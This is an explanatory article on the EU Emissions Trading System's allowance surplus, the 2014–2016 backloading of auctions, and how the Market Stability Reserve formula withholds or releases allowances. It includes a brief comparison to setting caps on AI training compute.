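# Backloading and the Market Stability Reserve: automatic supply adjustment in EU emissions trading, and whether it could work for an AI compute cap

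## What is an allowance surplus, and why does it matter whether a cap binds?

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It opened in 2005 and applies to power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, shipping. It covers around 40% of EU emissions, according to *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief (Dwyer, 2026).

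After the 2008 financial crisis, the companies in the system accumulated far more permits than they needed, and the price of a permit fell too low to give them much reason to cut emissions. The EU first postponed some of its permit sales between 2014 and 2016, a step known as backloading. In 2019 it started the Market Stability Reserve (MSR), which withholds permits from sale by formula when too many are unused, and in 2023 it cancelled most of the permits in the reserve. Both measures address the same difficulty, which is that legislators fix the supply of permits years ahead and nobody can forecast demand that far.

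### How an allowance works

The permit in this market is called an allowance. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), which founded the system, defines it as a transferable right "to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent during a specified period". Carbon dioxide equivalent measures other greenhouse gases by their warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. The cap is the total number of allowances that authorities may legally issue for a year. According to Dwyer, it shrinks by 1.7% a year up to 2020, 2.2% from 2021 and 4.3% over 2024–2027.

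Governments currently auction about 57% of allowances and give companies the other 43% for free ("free allocation") so that industries do not move production to countries with looser climate rules. After the end of each year, every company must surrender, or permanently hand in, one allowance for each tonne it emitted. Companies can buy any allowances they lack from other companies and sell any they can spare.

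In an invented example, a cement works emits 100,000 tonnes a year. It receives 70,000 allowances free and needs 30,000 more, which would cost €600,000 at an auction price of €20 each. Burning waste wood in place of some of its coal would cut emissions by 10,000 tonnes, at an extra cost of €15 per tonne cut. That is cheaper than buying allowances, so the works makes the change, emits 90,000 tonnes and buys only 20,000 allowances.

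Then a recession comes. Orders fall and the works emits only 60,000 tonnes, but it still receives its 70,000 free allowances. It surrenders 60,000 and banks the other 10,000, meaning it keeps them for a later year instead of selling them. Thousands of other firms also have allowances to spare and few want to buy, so the price drops to €7. When orders recover in the third year, the wood costs more than the allowances it would save, so the works goes back to burning coal alone and emits 100,000 tonnes. It has still complied with the law every year, because it covers these emissions with its 70,000 free allowances, the 10,000 it banked and another 20,000 that it buys for €140,000.

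The surplus is the total number of allowances that the authorities have issued and nobody has yet used.

### A binding cap and a slack one

A cap binds when it makes participants emit less than they otherwise would, and is slack when it doesn't. High compliance is no evidence of whether a cap binds. In May 2013, the European Commission's *EU ETS* (2013) reported both that less than 1% of installations had failed to surrender enough allowances for the previous year and that the surplus had almost doubled.

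Without banking, the test would be easy: compare the cap for a year with what participants would have emitted in that year had there been no cap. Banking turns this into a comparison of running totals. Write C for the cap in a given year and E for emissions. The bank at the end of the year is then

bank = last year's bank + C − E,

and it cannot fall below zero. Participants can carry on as they please until their total emissions since the start catch up with the total of all the caps since the start.

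Suppose a cap starts at 100 million tonnes and falls by 2 million tonnes a year, while participants would emit 90 million tonnes a year without it. The table shows selected years.

| Year | Cap (million) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Bank at year end (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 94 | 90 | 28 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| 7 | 88 | 90 | 28 |
| 9 | 84 | 90 | 18 |
| 11 | 80 | 90 | 0 |
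| 12 | 78 | 78 | 0 |

The cap drops below emissions in year 7, but the bank covers the gap for five years, so participants first have to cut emissions in year 12. If legislators notice the problem in year 6 and set every later cap 5 million tonnes lower than planned, the caps for years 7, 8 and 9 become 83, 81 and 79 million. Participants still emit 90 million tonnes in each of those years, drawing the bank down to 23, then 14, then 3 million. The tougher cap doesn't reduce emissions until year 10, three years after it takes effect.

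This example assumes that companies plan only one year at a time. Companies that expected scarcity in year 12 would save allowances for it, make some of the cheaper cuts early and pay something for an allowance even in year 6. That price above zero would show that the future scarcity was already having some effect. The size of the effect depends on how far ahead companies plan and whether they believe the cap will still be in place in the scarce years. A cap with a large bank of saved allowances is therefore often weak rather than wholly slack, and the price is the best available indication of how weak.

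### The surplus at the end of 2012

The EU carbon market runs in trading periods, or phases. Phase 2 ran from 2008 to 2012 and began with supply and emissions nearly equal. The table below, from the European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012), covers the first four years of the phase. The last row is a running total of the yearly differences.

| Millions | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
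|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances issued and international credits used | 2,076 | 2,105 | 2,204 | 2,336 |
| Emissions (tonnes) | 2,100 | 1,860 | 1,919 | 1,886 |
| Surplus to date | −24 | 220 | 505 | 955 |

The recession cut output, which lowered emissions. Companies also met part of their obligations with international credits, which are certificates from emission-cutting projects outside the EU. Each credit they used left one allowance unused.

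The spare allowances were spread unevenly across sectors. CDC Climat Research's *Tendances Carbone*, a monthly market newsletter, reports that steelmakers received 71.9 million more allowances than they needed for their 2011 emissions and cement producers 62.4 million more, while power stations and other combustion plants received 79.4 million too few. Like the cement works above, industry had allowances to spare. Power companies were the natural buyers, but they needed too few to use up the surplus.

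By the end of 2012 companies had banked 1,749,540,826 allowances, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). That is about 94% of the 1.867 billion tonnes that power stations and factories emitted in 2012, so these installations could have gone nearly a year without new allowances. Other counts from the time are higher. In May 2013 the Commission put the surplus at "almost two billion", probably because it included allowances for the next phase that governments had sold early.

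Not all of this stock was excess. Power companies sell electricity well before they generate it and buy allowances at the same time to fix their costs, so a working market always holds some unused allowances. In its *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Commission rounded the bank to 1,750 million and subtracted 833 million, the surplus above which the MSR now withholds allowances, to get an excess of 917 million. The figure is useful, but it applies a later legal threshold to 2012 and does not measure what companies needed that year.

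An allowance cost €6.64 in December 2012, according to CDC Climat Research, and the exchange EEX recorded daily prices between €5.73 and €7.07 for its December 2012 contract. One of the quickest ways to cut emissions is to generate electricity from gas instead of coal. According to the newsletter, gas would have become cheaper than coal for German power companies in 2013 at a carbon price of €30.80, between four and five times the December 2012 price. International credits cost 40 cents, so a company with the right to use one could surrender it and keep an allowance worth over €6, which added to the surplus.

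Some respondents to a European Commission consultation, summarised in its *Impact Assessment* (2014), thought the surplus was not a problem. The cap was the goal, emissions were below it, and a low price meant only that Europe needed few further cuts to meet its target. The argument is sound on its own terms, and it might be enough for a cap meant to last only until 2020. The Commission replied that cheap compliance now could make it more expensive to meet the EU's long-term goal of cutting emissions to 80–95% below 1990 levels by 2050. Power stations last for decades, so a company that builds a coal plant because allowances are cheap will be emitting from it, or writing it off, long after the surplus has gone. The assessment also cites a survey from early 2013 in which 20% of operators said that the system no longer had a significant effect on emission reductions. This is thin support, because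 it leaves open what the other 80% thought, and the gap between the carbon price and the cost of switching fuel is stronger evidence.

Without intervention, the surplus would probably have lasted for years. *Strengthening the EU emissions trading scheme and raising climate ambition* (2012), by Greenpeace and WWF, forecast that allowances would not be scarce until 2024. Both groups were campaigning for intervention, but the European Commission's projections were no more optimistic. In its main scenario, the Commission expected the surplus to pass 2.6 billion allowances by 2020. Even if the cap fell faster from 2021, in line with a 40% cut in EU emissions by 2030, it expected around 2.3 billion unused allowances or more to remain in 2028. As in the second example above, lowering the cap does little for years when the bank is that large.

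### Renegotiate, delay or write a rule

A regulator in this position has three courses open.

The direct remedy is to renegotiate the cap. The EU could have cancelled a block of allowances outright, made the cap fall faster, or adopted a higher target for 2020, which the European Commission estimated would require removing about 1.4 billion allowances. The Commission, the EU's executive, would have had to propose any of these changes, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, would have had to agree. A faster decline would also have worked too gradually to deal with the existing surplus. Cancellation works at once, but it corrects for only one shock, so the cap would have to be renegotiated after the next recession.

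Delaying the supply of allowances is easier to agree on than changing the cap, because the regulator sells fewer now and more later, and the total stays the same. The European Commission proposed this as an immediate measure in November 2012, and it became known as backloading. The Commission acknowledged from the start that postponing auctions would slow the build-up but would not reduce the underlying surplus of around 2 billion allowances.

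The remaining option is a rule that adjusts supply automatically. Legislators decide in advance what to measure, what reading should trigger a change, and how many allowances to withhold or put back. Supply can then respond when demand changes with the economy, fuel prices and other climate policies. In the consultation, the European Commission found broad agreement that any such mechanism should leave no room for discretion, so that nobody would need to intervene ad hoc again. Stakeholders also wanted it to respond to the quantity of allowances rather than their price. The drawback is that legislators must choose the numbers before they know what shocks are coming. If the rule is in ordinary legislation, legislators can also change it later.

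### The same choice for limits on AI compute

People who propose a cap on AI compute face this choice too. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The parties to an agreement could set the cap per training run, per year or on the stock of chips, but they would have to guess years ahead how much compute developers will want. If the guess is too high, the cap may not bind even if everyone complies, and the parties must then reopen the agreement, hold back part of the permitted compute for a time, or rely on a rule they wrote at the outset for adjusting the cap. Reopening would probably be harder for rival states than it was for the EU, which has a standing legislature and can amend its own law without unanimity.

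## What did backloading do between 2014 and 2016?

The EU first tried delaying auctions. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 176/2014* (2014) cut planned auctions by 400 million allowances in 2014, 300 million in 2015 and 200 million in 2016. It scheduled the same 900 million to return to auction, 300 million in 2019 and 600 million in 2020. Free allocation and the cap for the 2013 to 2020 trading period did not change.

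The Commission's impact assessment for the measure (European Commission, 2014) compares schedules that would have withheld 400 million, 900 million or 1.2 billion allowances and returned them all by 2020. Two of these schedules include the cuts of 400, 300 and 200 million that later became law, but with the first cut in 2013. The cuts began a year later than that because the European Parliament took so long to agree to them.

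### Four votes in ten months

The founding directive did not specify how governments should spread their auctions over a trading period. Before changing the auction schedule, the Commission therefore asked the Parliament and the Council to amend the directive to make clear that it had the power to do so. The Reuters reporters Garside and Lewis (2013) write in *EU parliament rejects carbon market rescue fix* that the Commission wanted the amendment agreed quickly, by the end of 2012.

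Power companies supported the plan, and so did Shell, which wanted to sell more natural gas. Energy-intensive industries opposed it because they expected higher energy costs while American competitors had cheap shale gas. Poland also opposed it, and the German government was too divided to take a position. In April 2013, the majority in the Parliament objected because they felt that interfering with supply would undermine confidence in the system, according to WiredGov's *Parliament opposes higher "polluter's permit" price* (2013).

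| Date | Question before the Parliament | For backloading | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2013 | Should the Commission have power to move auctions? | 315 | 334 | 63 |
| 3 July 2013 | Should it have that power for one use only? | 344 | 311 | 46 |
| 10 December 2013 | Final text, agreed with the Council | 385 | 284 | 24 |
| 6 February 2014 | Should the Commission's schedule go ahead? | 306 | 276 | 14 |

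The April count comes from the European Parliament's official record of the procedure, *Greenhouse gas emission allowance trading*, which has separate entries for July and December. The Parliament reversed itself eleven weeks after the April defeat, although an analyst at Thomson Reuters Point Carbon, a market intelligence firm, had told Modern Power Systems after that defeat that backloading was "politically dead".

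The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1359/2013/EU* (2013) set conditions on backloading. The Commission could move auctions only in exceptional circumstances, and only if an assessment found no significant impact on industries that might move production abroad (carbon leakage). It could do so once, for at most 900 million allowances. The Commission postponed the full 900 million straight away, so any further postponement in the same trading period would have needed another law.

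The Parliament could still block the schedule, but let it through by 30 votes (European Parliament, *Decision to raise no objections to draft Commission regulation*, 2014). Delay had also become a problem by then, because the European Commission (2013) had proposed shrinking the 2014 cut by 100 million allowances for every quarter of delay after March and moving the difference to 2015 and 2016. The regulation entered into force on 27 February 2014, in time for the full cut of 400 million.

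### Why a delay might change nothing

There is a simple economic argument that backloading was pointless. If companies can bank allowances, and already hold more spare ones than the regulator withholds, they can use their own stock to cover the shortfall in the auctions and replenish it later. Total supply doesn't change, so the price shouldn't either.

In an invented example on roughly the real scale, companies hold 2,000 million spare allowances at the end of 2013. Their emissions each year up to 2020 exactly match the number of allowances the original plan would issue, so without backloading this bank of spare allowances would stay at 2,000 million.

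| Year | Change to auctions (million) | Bank at year end without backloading (million) | Bank at year end with backloading (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −400 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 2015 | −300 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| 2016 | −200 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 2018 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 2019 | +300 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 2020 | +600 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The bank of unused allowances never comes close to zero, so nobody has to emit less in any year. By the end of 2020, the bank is back to the size it would have been without backloading.

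To get a price, suppose that after 2020 the cap falls and companies use 250 million more allowances a year than the authorities issue. The bank then runs out at the end of 2028, and from that point companies have to make cuts that cost €20 a tonne. Anyone who holds an allowance until then wants a return of 8% a year. At the end of 2014, 14 years earlier, an allowance is therefore worth

€20 ÷ 1.08¹⁴ = €6.81.

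Backloading doesn't change the €20 or the date, so the price stays at €6.81. If excitement about smaller auctions pushed the price to €8, holders could expect to earn less than 7% a year as it rose to €20, so they would sell and the price would fall back.

### Where the argument could fail

The conclusion depends on companies looking 14 years ahead. Many probably don't, but short planning horizons could have made backloading effective only if something else made allowances scarce within them. A company planning three years ahead in 2014 would expect smaller auctions and wouldn't consider the allowances' later return, but it would also expect more than a billion spare allowances throughout those three years. It would have no reason to expect a shortage, so it would value an allowance at less than €6.81 with or without backloading.

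Hedging could do that. Power companies hedge by holding allowances against electricity they have already sold. If they insisted on holding 1,300 million allowances in the example, the bank would be 200 million too small from 2016 to 2018. The price would rise until some of them hedged less or somebody emitted less, and it would ease again once the auctions grew. According to its 2014 regulation, the Commission had already brought some auctions forward in 2011, to before 2013, partly to meet hedging needs in the first years of the new trading period. But backloading would have raised the price this way only if hedgers needed a very large stock, because the example's bank never falls below 1,100 million, well above the MSR's threshold of 833 million.

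A risk premium would have a milder effect. Investors, or companies acting like investors, end up holding the allowances that nobody needs for hedging. Because allowances are risky, the more of them these holders have, the higher the return they are likely to demand. If they want 12% a year instead of 8%, the price at the end of 2014 is €4.09. If backloading removes enough allowances to lower the required return to 8% for five of the 14 years, the price becomes €4.91. The change in timing alone raises the price by 20%, though this increase disappears as the allowances return.

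The weakest premise was that the allowances would return at all. In a February 2013 Thomson Reuters Point Carbon survey, 65% of market participants expected backloading to happen and 64% expected permits to be cancelled (reported in TriplePundit, 2013). In the example, cancelling the 900 million would leave 1,100 million in the bank at the end of 2020, and the bank would run out in 2025, three years earlier. With the same €20 and 8%, the price at the end of 2014 would be €8.58 instead of €6.81. For anyone who expected cancellation, the vote on postponing auctions was also a sign of whether the EU would eventually reduce supply permanently.

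### How prices reacted to the news

The Parliament's votes on backloading moved the price a great deal, and often downwards whichever way the vote went. They should hardly have moved it if delay were neutral and everyone believed it was.

In January 2013 one parliamentary committee rejected the plan and the allowance price fell to a record low of €2.81, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The next month another committee voted in favour. Analysts had expected approval to add €1–2, but the price dropped from €5 to €4.50, according to Carbon Brief. One explanation at the time was that traders saw the vote as half-hearted support because the committee had refused to fast-track the plan.

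The largest fall came on 16 April 2013, when the full Parliament rejected the plan. The futures price, for delivery that December, closed at €3.09 after closing at €4.76 the day before, according to Deeney, Cummins and colleagues (2016), in *Influences from the European Parliament on EU Emissions Prices*. During the day it had touched €2.63. The drop from close to close is 35%, although some accounts give 43%. The larger number is almost certainly the log return, a measure that researchers use because it adds up neatly over several days:

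ln(3.09 ÷ 4.76) = −0.432.

For small price changes it nearly equals the percentage change, but not for a fall this large. From October 2007 to February 2014, the period Deeney and colleagues studied, a typical daily movement (one standard deviation) was 0.033, so the fall was about 13 times as large.

A price move on a single day might be chance, or other news might explain it. Economists deal with this through event studies. They estimate how the price normally behaves, use that to predict what it would have done without the announcement, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted price as the announcement's effect.

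*Politics matters* (Koch, Grosjean and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to 29 announcements about the supply of allowances. The study used a statistical technique that allows for disagreement among researchers about which factors drive the carbon price, and for changes in those factors' influence over time. It found a series of strong price drops while the EU was deciding on backloading, but price rises on news of the EU's climate and energy packages for 2020 and 2030. Koch and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that traders were losing confidence in political support for reform, and probably in the carbon market as a whole.

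MCC, the institute where Koch worked, published more detail in its release *EU-ETS will need tweaking after climate treaty* (2016). The announcements date from 2008 to 2014. The carbon price was €9 in November 2012 and later fell below €3, and the Parliament's eventual approval of backloading did little to reverse the fall. The release attributes only 10% of the price decline to the recession and renewable energy, and most of the drops to politics. This is a stronger claim than the one in the study's own summary, which calls the results "consistent with" a loss of confidence. An event study can show that the price moved when the news came out, but not what traders were thinking.

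An earlier draft of the study reported daily price movements of −43% to +18% and concluded that temporarily withdrawing allowances had failed to raise price expectations. Garside (2015), in *Backloading failed to raise price expectations in EU ETS*, includes the Commission's reply that backloading was a stopgap, not an explicit attempt to raise the price. This is a fair point about the official purpose, but withdrawing allowances without changing the price gives companies no new reason to cut emissions.

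Deeney and colleagues also studied 29 events, but theirs were European Parliament decisions on anything related to emissions trading. They estimated normal price behaviour from the 20 trading days before each event window, which ran from five days before the decision to five days after it. On average, the price fell on the day of a decision and kept falling over the following week. The falls were concentrated among decisions that came from the EU's institutions rather than from political groups, were taken when market sentiment was low, or had received little press coverage. The rejection of backloading met all three conditions.

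The study by Deeney and colleagues is limited evidence about backloading, because only two of its 29 decisions concerned backloading, the April rejection and the December approval. Others dealt with matters as distant as a financial transaction tax. The study is better evidence that the carbon market reacted badly to legislative uncertainty in general. Deeney and colleagues ran their tests both with and without 16 April 2013 to keep one extreme day from driving the results.

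Together, the reactions count against the simple version of the neutrality argument, but they do not show that the timing of auctions matters. Traders could have believed that timing made no difference and still have sold in April 2013, because they took the vote as a sign that the Parliament was unlikely to do anything stronger. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of Koch's co-authors, took a similar view on the day of the vote, arguing in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2013) against ad hoc intervention in the market and for credible 2030 targets.

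### Prices while the auctions were smaller

The event studies mostly cover the period when backloading was being debated, not when it operated. Deeney and colleagues' price data end on 5 February 2014, before backloading reduced any auctions.

Prices made no lasting recovery in the years that followed. According to Garside, futures traded above €6 when the idea surfaced in early 2012 and below that level when the Parliament gave its final approval two years later. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (Friedrich, Fries and colleagues, 2019) describes prices as persistently low in the years before 2018, when they took off. This fits the view that temporarily withholding 900 million allowances would do little in a market with a surplus of around 2 billion. It does not prove that view, because prices might have been even lower without backloading.

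Isolating the effect of backloading requires a model of what prices would have been without it. *Weitzman Meets Taylor* (Benmir, Roman and Taschini, 2025) builds one for the period that began in 2013 and finds that regulators' changes to supply were among the main drivers of the price, along with energy prices, the cost of cutting emissions and demand for allowances linked to the energy transition. But that period also includes the creation and later strengthening of the MSR, so the effect of supply changes can't be attributed to backloading alone.

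### The allowances that did not come back

The promise to return the backloaded allowances to auction lasted less than two years. In October 2015, when the last 200 million had yet to be withheld, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (2015) created the MSR and required the 900 million to be placed in it instead.

The reason was the surplus, which the legislators, like the Commission before them, expected to last for over a decade. They wrote that auctioning another 900 million allowances in 2019 and 2020 would undermine the reserve. The reserve was to take in 12% of the surplus each year, or about 240 million allowances from a surplus of 2 billion, so auctioning the 900 million would have offset nearly four years of intake at that rate.

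After the transfer, the allowances still existed and could return to auction if the surplus became small enough, but they no longer had a return date. In 2023 the EU cancelled most of the allowances in the reserve. Some traders had told Point Carbon in 2013 that they expected cancellation.

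## How does the Market Stability Reserve decide how many allowances to withhold or release?

Once a year the European Commission counts the surplus of allowances and uses a fixed formula to calculate how many allowances governments must withhold from or add to auctions over the twelve months starting in September. Neither the Commission nor the governments can pick a different number without a change in the law. The reserve changes only the number of allowances auctioned, so free allocation stays the same and companies keep their banked allowances.

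### Counting the surplus

The official count of the surplus is the total number of allowances in circulation (TNAC). It is a running total, like the bank in the earlier examples:

TNAC = supply since 2008 − demand since 2008.

In June 2026, the European Commission published these figures for the end of 2025:

| Item | Allowances |
|---|---|
| Banked from 2008–2012 | 1,749,540,826 |
| Free allocation, 2013–2025 | 9,229,697,547 |
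| Auctions, 2013–2025 | 8,779,406,500 |
| Government cancellations under the Effort Sharing Regulation | 36,984,541 |
| Sales for the NER300 funding programme | 300,000,000 |
| International credits used, 2013–2020 | 497,248,017 |
| Total supply | 20,592,877,431 |
| Emissions, 2013–2025 (tonnes) | 19,568,644,185 |
| Voluntary cancellations | 739,044 |
| Total demand | 19,569,383,229 |
| TNAC (supply minus demand) | 1,023,494,202 |

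The allowances in the reserve do not appear in the table because governments never auctioned them. The table does have a row for the Effort Sharing Regulation, which sets national targets for emissions outside the carbon market. Some governments may meet part of their target by cancelling allowances they would otherwise have auctioned. The TNAC still includes these cancelled allowances, even though nobody can use them any more.

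The TNAC is the difference between two very large totals and equals only about 5% of supply. A 1% error in total emissions would change it by 196 million allowances, more than the reserve will withhold based on this count. Because the totals are cumulative, an omission also affects every later count until somebody corrects it.

Between 2012 and 2023, for example, airlines needed more allowances than the authorities issued for aviation, and they bought the difference from the rest of the market. They have long since used those allowances, but the TNAC still counts them as available because it includes aviation only from 2024.

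### The rule in force

The formula has four parts:

| TNAC at the end of the year | Change to auctions over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the TNAC |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the TNAC minus 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Release 100 million from the reserve |

At the end of 2024 the TNAC was 1,148,049,585. This is above 1,096 million, so the intake was

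0.24 × 1,148,049,585 = 275,531,900.

A year later the TNAC had fallen below 1,096 million, and the intake became

1,023,494,202 − 833,000,000 = 190,494,202.

At 24% it would have been about 246 million.

The limit of 1,096 million is the point where the two intake formulas give the same result. If T is the TNAC in millions, then 0.24T = T − 833, so T = 833 ÷ 0.76 = 1,096. Each additional unused allowance increases the intake by one below that point, but by only 0.24 above it.

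Each country withholds allowances in proportion to its share of the auctions. Until the end of 2030, this calculation leaves out the extra allowances that lower-income countries receive for solidarity, so those countries give up less. Governments then have fewer allowances to sell, but in 2021 the European Commission expected higher prices and the system's extension to more sectors to make up for the lost revenue.

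Under the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (2015), allowances released from the reserve go back to countries in the order, and according to the shares, in which they came in. If the reserve holds fewer than 100 million, it releases all of them. The decision also allows for a release triggered by price. In its original wording, 100 million allowances return to auction if the TNAC is not below 400 million but the authorities adopt measures under Article 29a of the founding directive, which deals with excessive price rises. The decision has no equivalent for prices that are too low, so the reserve withholds more allowances only if the surplus is large enough.

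### What the reserve has withheld

The Commission has published the TNAC for every year since 2016. The 2016 count did not affect any auctions because the reserve began operating in January 2019 and used the most recent count then available. The table gives the four latest counts.

| End of year | TNAC (million) | Intake (million) | Auctions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1,135 | about 272 | September 2023 to August 2024 |
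| 2023 | about 1,112 | 266.8 | September 2024 to August 2025 |
| 2024 | 1,148.0 | 275.5 | September 2025 to August 2026 |
| 2025 | 1,023.5 | 190.5 | September 2026 to August 2027 |

The approximate figures are calculated from other numbers that the European Commission published. For 2023, the TNAC is the intake divided by 24%. The 2022 figure is based on the 270.5 million allowances that the EU cancelled on 1 January 2025 to bring the reserve down to 400 million. This number should equal the intake during 2024, which was based on the 2022 count for eight months and the 2023 count for the other four.

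The surplus fell in 2025 only because of the reserve. The TNAC dropped by about 125 million during the year, while the reserve took in about 270 million allowances. If governments had auctioned those allowances and emissions had been the same, the surplus would have grown by around 145 million.

### The jump at 833 million

Under the original 2015 decision, the intake was 12% of the TNAC, unless that came to less than 100 million allowances, in which case governments withheld nothing. The smallest TNAC that triggered an intake was therefore 100 million ÷ 0.12 = 833 million, a number the decision does not state. In 2018 legislators doubled both numbers, to 24% and 200 million, so the threshold stayed at 833 million.

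A minimum intake makes sense to avoid adjusting auctions for trivial amounts, but it created a sharp jump in the number of allowances withheld. The table compares the doubled rule with the one now in force.

| TNAC (million) | Intake with a 200 million minimum (million) | Intake under the current rule (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 0 | 0 |
| 840 | 202 | 7 |
| 900 | 216 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 167 |
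| 1,100 | 264 | 264 |

Under the earlier rule, a market with 830 million unused allowances kept all of them. If it had 840 million, 202 million were withheld from its auctions, which left it with 638 million, all else being equal, or 192 million fewer than if it had started with 830 million. Near the limit, a small error in a trader's forecast of emissions could therefore throw off their forecast of supply by about 200 million allowances.

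In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission called this a "threshold effect" and said it needed correcting. The 2023 reform corrected it by adding the band between 833 and 1,096 million, in which the intake rises gradually from zero. The counts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were all above the band, so the band first affected the intake with the 2025 count.

The reform left a similar jump at the lower end of the range. The reserve releases nothing when the TNAC is 401 million, but it releases 100 million allowances when the TNAC is 399 million.

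### Why leave 400 to 833 million in the market?

Dividing 100 million by 0.12 gives 833 million, but allowing a surplus that large needs a separate justification. The usual one is that power companies need allowances for hedging. If the reserve withheld too many, these companies would have to compete for the rest even in a year when emissions were well below the cap. The range of 400 to 833 million reflects estimates of how many allowances they need for hedging.

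However, power companies need fewer allowances for hedging as the sector gets cleaner. A company that replaces a coal plant with wind turbines, for example, no longer needs allowances for that electricity. A fixed range therefore leaves more surplus allowances in the market than companies need for hedging.

### The delay between emissions and auctions

The rule responds slowly, because the Commission cannot count the surplus until companies have reported their emissions. For emissions in 2025, the steps were:

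| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January to December 2025 | Companies emit |
| 31 March 2026 | Deadline for reporting verified emissions |
| 1 April 2026 | The Commission extracts the data |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the TNAC |
| 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027 | Governments withhold 190 million allowances, one twelfth each month |

After publication, the auction platforms also have to revise their calendars. In 2025 the European Commission announced the changes on 28 July, five weeks before the new intake began.

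If a factory cut its emissions in January 2025, the auctions would first reflect this 20 months later, in September 2026. The wait would be nine months for a cut in December 2025. The delay is 20 months when measured from the middle of the year in which companies emit to the middle of the period in which governments withhold allowances. When the pandemic reduced emissions in the spring of 2020, the rule could not adjust auctions in response until September 2021.

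The reserve's delay matters less if companies look ahead. The formula is public, so traders can use data on power generation and industrial output to estimate the next intake long before June, and the price can change before auction volumes do. If companies plan only a year at a time, the surplus can depress the price for well over a year before the reserve begins to reduce that surplus.

The delay also means that the rule can withhold too much. When the Commission took its count at the end of 2025, governments still had eight months of the previous intake to withhold, about 184 million allowances, and the formula did not subtract them. Suppose that from then on planned supply exactly matches emissions:

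| Date | Allowances withheld since the previous row (million) | Surplus (million) |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | – | 1,023 |
| End of August 2026 | 184 | 840 |
| End of December 2026 | 63 | 776 |
| End of August 2027 | 127 | 649 |

The current formula should bring the surplus down to 833 million, but in this example the surplus falls to 649 million. It then stays there, because the reserve neither withholds nor releases allowances when the surplus is between 400 and 833 million. If the formula had first subtracted the 184 million, the new intake would have been only 7 million.

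The actual shortfall may well be smaller. In 2025 planned supply exceeded emissions by around 145 million allowances, and another year like that would offset most of the shortfall. But the example shows that a rule with no discretion can still miss its target because it relies on an old count.

### The changes proposed in July 2026

On 17 July 2026, the Commission proposed new numbers for the reserve as part of a wider reform. The Parliament and the Council must both agree, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target for a deal. Europalov's *Kvotehandel* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, still listed the reform as a proposal in September 2026, so the current rule remains in force and determines the intake that began that month.

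The changes to the formula would start in 2028, according to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), a summary by the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP). The intake rate would fall from 24% to 12%, and the release of allowances would become gradual. The table compares the two rules, using the proposed numbers for 2028.

| TNAC (million) | Current rule (million) | Proposed rule (million) |
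|---|---|---|
| 250 | Release 100 | Release 100 |
| 350 | Release 100 | Release 50 |
| 390 | Release 100 | Release 10 |
| 600 | No change | No change |
| 900 | Withhold 67 | Withhold 67 |
| 1,000 | Withhold 167 | Withhold 120 |
| 1,200 | Withhold 288 | Withhold 144 |
| 2,000 | Withhold 480 | Withhold 240 |

When the TNAC is between 300 and 400 million, the release would be 400 million minus the TNAC, which would remove the remaining jump. The percentage intake would apply above 947 million instead of 1,096 million, because the two intake formulas would meet at 833 ÷ 0.88 = 947 million.

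The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) presents the proposed cut in the intake rate to 12% as a way to keep more allowances in the market for longer. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2023/852* (2023) had kept the rate at 24% until the end of 2030 on the grounds that 12% would not prevent a significant increase in the surplus. The proposal would bring the return to 12% forward by three years.

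How much this matters depends on the size of the surplus. In *Out of balance*, an assessment for the German research organisation Öko-Institut, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) modelled the market under the proposal. They found that keeping the rate at 24% would make little difference, because they projected that the surplus would mostly stay within the band where the reserve takes in the whole excess at either rate.

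The rate would matter after a large shock, such as a surplus of 2,000 million allowances, about the size of the one in 2013. This example assumes that planned supply matches emissions, the limit stays at 833 million and each intake happens at once. At 24%, the surplus falls to 1,520 million, then 1,155 million, then 878 million, and reaches 833 million in the fourth year. At 12%, it takes seven years. Legislators created the reserve because of a surplus of that size, so how it performs after a shock is a better test of the rate than how it performs in a calm decade.

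From 2028, the TNAC would account for the allowances that airlines bought from the rest of the market between 2012 and 2023, which would lower it by about 173 million.

The effect is large because the TNAC is now close to the limit. Applying the correction to the 2025 count lowers it to 850 million and cuts the intake from 190 million to about 17 million. If the Commission also removed the 37 million allowances that governments cancelled under the Effort Sharing Regulation, the count would fall to 814 million and the reserve would withhold nothing. For the auctions that began in September 2026, the intake therefore depends far more on what the Commission counts than on the choice between 12% and 24%, which would give intakes of about 123 million and 190 million.

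The proposal does not correct for the Effort Sharing cancellations. Graichen and colleagues expect the official TNAC to remain about 80 million above the number of allowances available to the market, and recommend examining whether to correct for this too.

**Falling thresholds.** From 2029, the limits and the maximum release would shrink by 4% a year. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) set out the numbers up to 2040, including these:

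| Million allowances | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage intake applies above | 947 | 872 | 711 | 580 |
| Intake begins above | 833 | 768 | 626 | 510 |
| Release begins below | 400 | 369 | 301 | 245 |
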